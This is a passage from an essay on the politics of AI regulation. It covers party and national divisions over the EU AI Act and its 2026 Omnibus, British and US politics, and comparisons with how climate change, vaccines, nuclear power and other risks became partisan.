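Party groups disagreed much less about general-purpose models such as GPT-4. In June 2023, they voted to make developers assess and reduce the risks of these models and register them in an EU database, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. Tudorache said all the groups supported these rules.

The dispute began in November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Euractiv (2023) quotes a parliamentary official who called this "a declaration of war". IAPP reports that Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the issue. Under the governments' approach, according to Fortune (2023), the law would cover a risky application such as ChatGPT, but not the GPT-4 model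 it runs on.

The three governments had different politics. Emmanuel Macron of France was a liberal, Olaf Scholz of Germany led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was a right-wing nationalist. Macron's party belonged to the same European group as Tudorache, and Scholz's to the same group as Benifei, so each of Parliament's two negotiators was opposing a government led by an ally.

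National industry explains the French and German positions on the AI Act better than party does. France had Mistral, a promising AI startup, and Cédric O, a former minister close to Macron, led its lobbying. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which the German companies SAP and Bosch backed. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* says both governments wanted looser rules to protect these national champions. Party still mattered within Germany, where the pro-market Free Democrats were the last in the coalition to drop their objections.

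The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 37 hours of negotiation. They kept legal duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and, by outside estimates, low enough to include GPT-4. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from 2025 lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the systemic risks.

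France accepted the deal after winning a promise of regular updates to the threshold and recognition of trade secrets. If the threshold rose as models grew, a company whose models stayed some way behind the most advanced ones would avoid the rules that apply above it. French members of the European Parliament then voted for the Act by 65 to 7.

### Who passed the 2026 Omnibus?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The final version, described in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, postpones duties on high-risk AI until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It also bans apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It leaves in place the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the votes are weak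 evidence of how each group views the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with the governments broke down a month later. Bracy (2026), in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, attributes the breakdown to a dispute over AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The EPP wanted these products regulated under each industry's own safety laws instead of the full AI Act. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the EPP, had been pushing for looser rules on industrial AI.

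This partly reversed the dispute of 2023. Parliament's center-right now wanted to loosen the rules, while several governments and the center-left resisted. Germany again sided with industry, but it was divided too. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the Social Democrats in Merz's coalition sent an urgent letter asking their European colleagues to oppose the change.

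The Greens blamed the EPP for the breakdown. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* claims that the EPP found a far-right majority to hold up the talks. Arba Kokalari, the EPP's lead negotiator, replied that Parliament had voted to simplify the Act and that the governments needed to take this seriously.

The charge was plausible, because the EPP had relied on votes from groups to its right in November 2025 to weaken rules on companies' environmental and human-rights duties. Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025) describes that vote, which was 382 to 249. But the EPP didn't need those groups to pass the AI Omnibus, which passed in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Only 33 of the votes in favor came from the ECR, the Patriots and the Europe of Sovereign Nations. If every participating member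 of these three groups had voted no, the Omnibus would still have passed by 390 to 225.

The EPP didn't need the votes of the three right-wing groups in March either. Those groups have about 193 members. Even if all of them voted for the negotiating position, at least 376 other members did too, enough to win if the 193 had voted no. These totals don't rule out that the EPP used the threat of a right-wing majority to bargain in April, or that right-wing votes helped pass individual amendments. If the EPP did use that threat, it achieved little, since the final deal exempted machinery but not medical devices or toys.

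In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, the ECR Group accused the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness and then voting against deeper cuts. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots tried to reject the final deal but lost by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and the Left, by contrast, disliked reopening the AI Act at all, though they welcomed the ban on sexual images. A member who abstained or voted no could therefore have thought the Omnibus went too far or not far enough.

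Members also divided by nationality. Among those who took part in the June vote, 73% of German members and 10% of French members voted for the Omnibus. Many of the French members belong to the far right, but Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that most French liberals and Socialists also abstained.

### Ideology, office or industry?

Ideology best predicts European politicians' views on AI when the dispute resembles an older one. The EPP wanted wider police powers and lighter rules for manufacturers, much as it would have if AI were not involved. Ideology explains much less about who takes catastrophic risk seriously. In Britain, a Conservative made that risk a priority, a Labour government postponed the law meant to address it, and another Labour prime minister later returned to the issue.

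In Britain, holding office seems to matter more than party. Labour promised binding rules when it was in opposition, and Camrose called for them after leaving government. Ministers must worry about losing investment and annoying Washington, while backbenchers can leave those problems to them. A British government with a secure majority can pass a bill without the opposition's help, so Labour can't blame the Conservatives for the delay. The European Parliament is a poorer test of this explanation because it has no fixed government and opposition.

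Where AI companies are based best explains the 2023 fight over general-purpose models. France behaved more like the California Democrats who opposed SB 1047 than like the Republican Party. This explanation also has limits, since many other EU governments had no major AI developer to protect but still had reason to want cheap AI and new investment.

The United States has all three divisions, but party is becoming more important there. Trump's 2024 coalition brought in wealthy opponents of AI regulation, and Democrats then campaigned against them. No British or European party has yet won an election by attacking AI companies. American politics still affects what Britain and the EU do, because most frontier developers are American and the US government can retaliate against foreign rules. Britain's newly elected center-left Labour government had promised an AI bill but delayed it, partly to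 please a Republican president.

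## What happens to a technology risk when it becomes partisan?

Climate change is the clearest example of a risk that became partisan. Over 25 years, Democrats grew more convinced that people were causing it while Republicans grew less convinced, and recent presidents have undone much of each other's climate policy. Other risks, including damage to the ozone layer and genetically modified food, never divided American voters in this way. Partisanship can also help reduce a risk, because it gives one party a reason to act.

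### Three explanations

Most people can't study a technical risk themselves, so they adopt the opinions of leaders they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party cues as shortcuts that save effort but are often unreliable. Cues from the opposing party, which political scientists call out-party cues, can also push people away from a position. A Republican who hears Al Gore warn about global warming may become more doubtful because the warning comes from Gore.

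The legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition instead explains people's views on risk by their values. It places people on two scales, from individualist to collectivist and from hierarchical to egalitarian. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* summarizes evidence that egalitarian and collectivist people worry more about climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution than hierarchical and individualist people do. An individualist might doubt a risk because accepting it would justify regulating business, even if no politician had mentioned the risk. The psychologist Sander van der Linden objects that the questions used to measure these values are so close to political opinions that the theory's explanation of political differences is partly circular.

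A new issue can also become part of an old dispute. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, writes that AI will probably "activate" familiar divisions rather than create new ones. He was replying to the economist Arnold Kling, who thinks left-wing activists have added AI to the causes they already had. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have polarized across whole areas of policy, not one issue at a time. If so, a voter who thinks of AI as a question of business regulation may not need any cue about AI itself to take a side.

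### How could anyone tell them apart?

The three explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When should opinions divide? | Among whom? | A useful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Soon after leaders take sides | Partisans who follow the news | Change the party of a policy's sponsor |
| Group values | Once people learn what the risk and its remedy involve, even if leaders are silent | People with strong values, in either party | Change the remedy, or the apparent values of the person defending it |
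| Absorption into old disputes | When the new issue becomes attached to an old one | People with firm views on the old issue | Present the same policy as being about jobs, defense or the environment |

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives, but it had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. Politicians' rhetoric therefore seems to explain much of their doubt about climate change, while their doubt about evolution must come from another source, such as religion.

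The evidence on AI is less decisive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think party cues may explain why supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens are more in favor of moderating AI's output. But both parties attract egalitarians, who might hold the same views without any cue.

*Support for AI Development* (2024) tracks American opinion month by month. Average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. The study suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party is in power. A Democratic victory in 2028 would test this. If Democrats quickly became the more supportive party, basic values would be a poor explanation for the partisan gap, because few people change their values in a month.

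### Climate change

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* asks whether rising temperatures are due more to human pollution or to natural changes.

| Blame human pollution | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change moved in opposite directions, by 18 and 24 points respectively. Only 6% of Republicans now worry "a great deal" about it, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. Policy divides the parties about as much. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want more federal action, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout ten years of polling. The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About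 Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), based on a survey of 3,524 adults.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame a long campaign by industry and conservative think tanks for climate skepticism. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that Republicans became more skeptical after Democratic politicians featured more heavily in climate news. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more doubt about it.

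*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the same two researchers, reports that Democratic leaders at times appeared in more than half of climate stories and nearly always supported climate science or policy. In 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories. Republican leaders appeared less and less often, and their message was mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than a fifth of their statements cast doubt on the science.

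This is good evidence that out-party cues matter, but it doesn't rule out the industry's role. Democrats may have spoken up more when Republican resistance was already growing, and the experiment measured only people's immediate reactions. Merkley and Stecula also accept that the industry campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders. If it kept them quiet, it helped make Democrats the main advocates for climate action. Republican voters might have reacted differently if more of their own leaders had also called for it.

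Before the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, Republicans and Democrats had similar beliefs about climate change. Similarly, in June 2025, Pew Research Center found them equally concerned about the growing use of AI. But prominent Republicans such as Hawley and Bannon say the danger from AI is real, whereas few said so about climate change.

### Four other technologies

Nuclear power divides voters less than climate change does. In 2024, Pew found that 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats wanted more nuclear plants. Cultural cognition fits this case fairly well, because egalitarians have long worried more about nuclear waste. Party leaders have fought much less over nuclear power than over climate change. The Senate voted 88 to 2 in 2024 to pass a law that speeds up the licensing of new reactors, so a moderate gap between voters doesn't have to stop Congress from acting.

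The hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines provide a closer comparison. Both viruses can spread through sex and cause cancer, but only the HPV vaccine started a political fight. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame decisions by Merck, the HPV vaccine's manufacturer. Health agencies had quietly approved the hepatitis B vaccine and every other required childhood vaccine. The HPV vaccine went through state legislatures instead, after Merck lobbied them to require it for schoolgirls.

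Kahan writes in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that political disputes blocked those laws in every state but one. In experiments, people tended to believe whichever claims about the vaccine suited their values, and signs of a conflict between groups made them more divided. The Cultural Cognition Project says the vaccine still carried a stigma about ten years after the fight died down.

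People had the same values when the hepatitis B vaccine arrived, so values alone can't explain why they reacted differently to the HPV vaccine. Values probably shape reactions to a vaccine only when there is a public fight over it. However, states wanted to give the hepatitis B vaccine to infants and the HPV vaccine to girls nearing puberty, and some parents would have objected to the HPV vaccine however it was introduced.

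Roughly 40% of articles that quoted an expert on genetically modified food also quoted a dissenting one, compared with 17% for climate change, according to the Breakthrough Institute essay. Yet Pew found in 2016 that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for health. Conflicting expert claims evidently don't split voters by party unless something else gives them a reason to take sides. That year Congress passed a national labeling law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont, and the Senate's 63 to 30 vote crossed party lines. But keeping an issue out of party politics doesn't make people well informed, and many Americans in both parties still fear food that most scientists consider safe.

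In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some of his officials resisted it, but White House economists found that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the treaty would cost. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, came to support international limits that would also bind its foreign competitors. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in 1988. Republican voters were hearing from a popular president of their own party that the problem was real.

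| Case | Did voters split by party? | What AI has in common with it | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Heavily | A worldwide danger, disputed forecasts, a rich industry | Heads of leading AI companies publicly warn about the danger |
| Nuclear power | Moderately | Rare but terrible accidents, military uses, unwelcome local buildings | A thief can copy a model far more easily than a reactor |
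| HPV vaccine | Over requiring it | Public fights in state legislatures before many people know much about the subject | Doctors could test the vaccine on volunteers before its release |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Hardly | Technical agencies that can test a product quietly | Agencies already had the authority to act |
| Genetically modified food | Hardly | Distrust of large companies, and state laws that Congress may override | No party made it a major election issue |
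| Ozone layer | No | A few large producers, and a need for international agreement | Manufacturers could develop substitutes |

Reagan's ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for AI, but also the hardest to copy. DuPont could sell a different chemical, whereas a frontier AI developer that gave up its most capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

### Experiments with party labels

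In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strongly a party label can affect people's views of a policy. He gave students either a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their own party, even when its plan contradicted their usual views, and they didn't think the label had affected them.

The nearest equivalent for AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). It told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. In one sample of 1,477 people who liked the Republican Party much better than the Democratic Party, 41% said yes. But the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not which party wanted to regulate it, so it doesn't show whether a Republican would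 reject a safety test because Bernie Sanders proposed it.

A better test would describe one bill, such as compulsory safety testing before release, in four ways: with no sponsor, a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor, or one of each. The number of people needed from each party for each version is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share who support the bill and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the answer is 392. About 1,570 Republicans and as many Democrats would therefore give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect in each party. If the Democratic label lowered Republican support but the joint label didn't, safety advocates would have a strong reason to find Republican sponsors first.

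### The votes in the next Congress

The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats will need from January 2027. It assumes that every member votes and that all the Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Votes Democrats have | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
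| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

Three House races were still undecided on December 1. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Democratic defections would matter more than those races. With every Democratic senator in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto, and each Democratic senator who opposed it would raise both numbers by one. If six opposed a ban on superintelligence, its supporters would need ten Republican senators to end a filibuster and 17 to override a veto by Trump.

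Democrats could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but Trump could still veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029. Budget reconciliation also avoids the filibuster but not the veto, and the Byrd Rule would probably exclude a plain safety rule, just as it threatened the plain moratorium on state laws. Attaching an AI rule to a defense bill could make a veto politically harder for Trump, but that would still take Republican votes in the Senate. Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help.

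### Should AI risk become partisan?

These numbers are the simplest argument against it. A party-line bill can't become law before 2029 unless Trump accepts it. Even when one party controls Congress and the White House, it usually needs votes from the other to pass laws. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties often fail to pass their main proposals, and that most of the proposals they do pass have support from the minority party.

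Partisan policies are also vulnerable after elections. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, in 2022 without any Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits. According to the Insurance Journal, Trump quickly reversed climate policies from the Biden era and earlier. He also revoked Biden's AI order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

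Efforts to address a risk can also lose public support when the issue becomes partisan. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. If that share fell by 24 points, as the share of Republicans who blame people for global warming did, only 37% would still want it. National support might barely change if Democrats became keener, but the Republican senators whose votes Democrats need would then have to back rules that most of their own supporters don't want. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early cooperation on AI may not last unless politicians work to preserve it.

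The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that private interests do best when few people are watching, and that their opponents gain by drawing more of the public into the fight. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) similarly found that managers usually win when voters aren't paying attention. By this reasoning, an AI debate confined to experts and lobbyists would suit AI companies.

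A party that has promised action on an issue also has a reason to give related bills floor time, which AI bills struggled to get in 2026. The Inflation Reduction Act passed because Democratic leaders had made climate change one of their main goals, and some of it survived the Republican cuts. The Affordable Care Act, which also passed without Republican votes, has lasted longer, and a Republican Congress failed to repeal it in 2017.

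Partisanship can also make elections more useful. Matthew Levendusky found in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010) that people hold more consistent opinions when the parties' positions are further apart. A voter who fears losing control of AI can't easily vote on that fear if both parties promise "responsible innovation".

Bipartisan agreement may also produce weak rules. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that notice and consent requirements win votes from both parties partly because Democrats see them as a first step, while Republicans may see them as a way to avoid anything stronger. A Democratic legislator in Illinois worried that simply notifying job applicants would give employers an excuse to use AI without fixing discrimination. A law that only required frontier developers to publish a safety plan could have the same problem.

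The case against partisanship seems stronger for the next two years, because Democrats can't pass a binding law alone. It could become weaker in 2029 if they also win the presidency, though they would still have to overcome or abolish the filibuster. It matters more for AI than for most issues that policy lasts, because one uncontrolled model released during a four-year gap could do permanent harm, while later governments can partly make up for the emissions added by a similar gap in climate policy.

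Parties can agree that a danger exists and still offer voters a choice about how to handle it. Republicans and Democrats argue about how many nuclear weapons to build but agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They could also argue about AI licensing, liability and federal power while agreeing that AI poses a danger. Climate policy became hard to settle partly because voters stopped agreeing on the problem itself.
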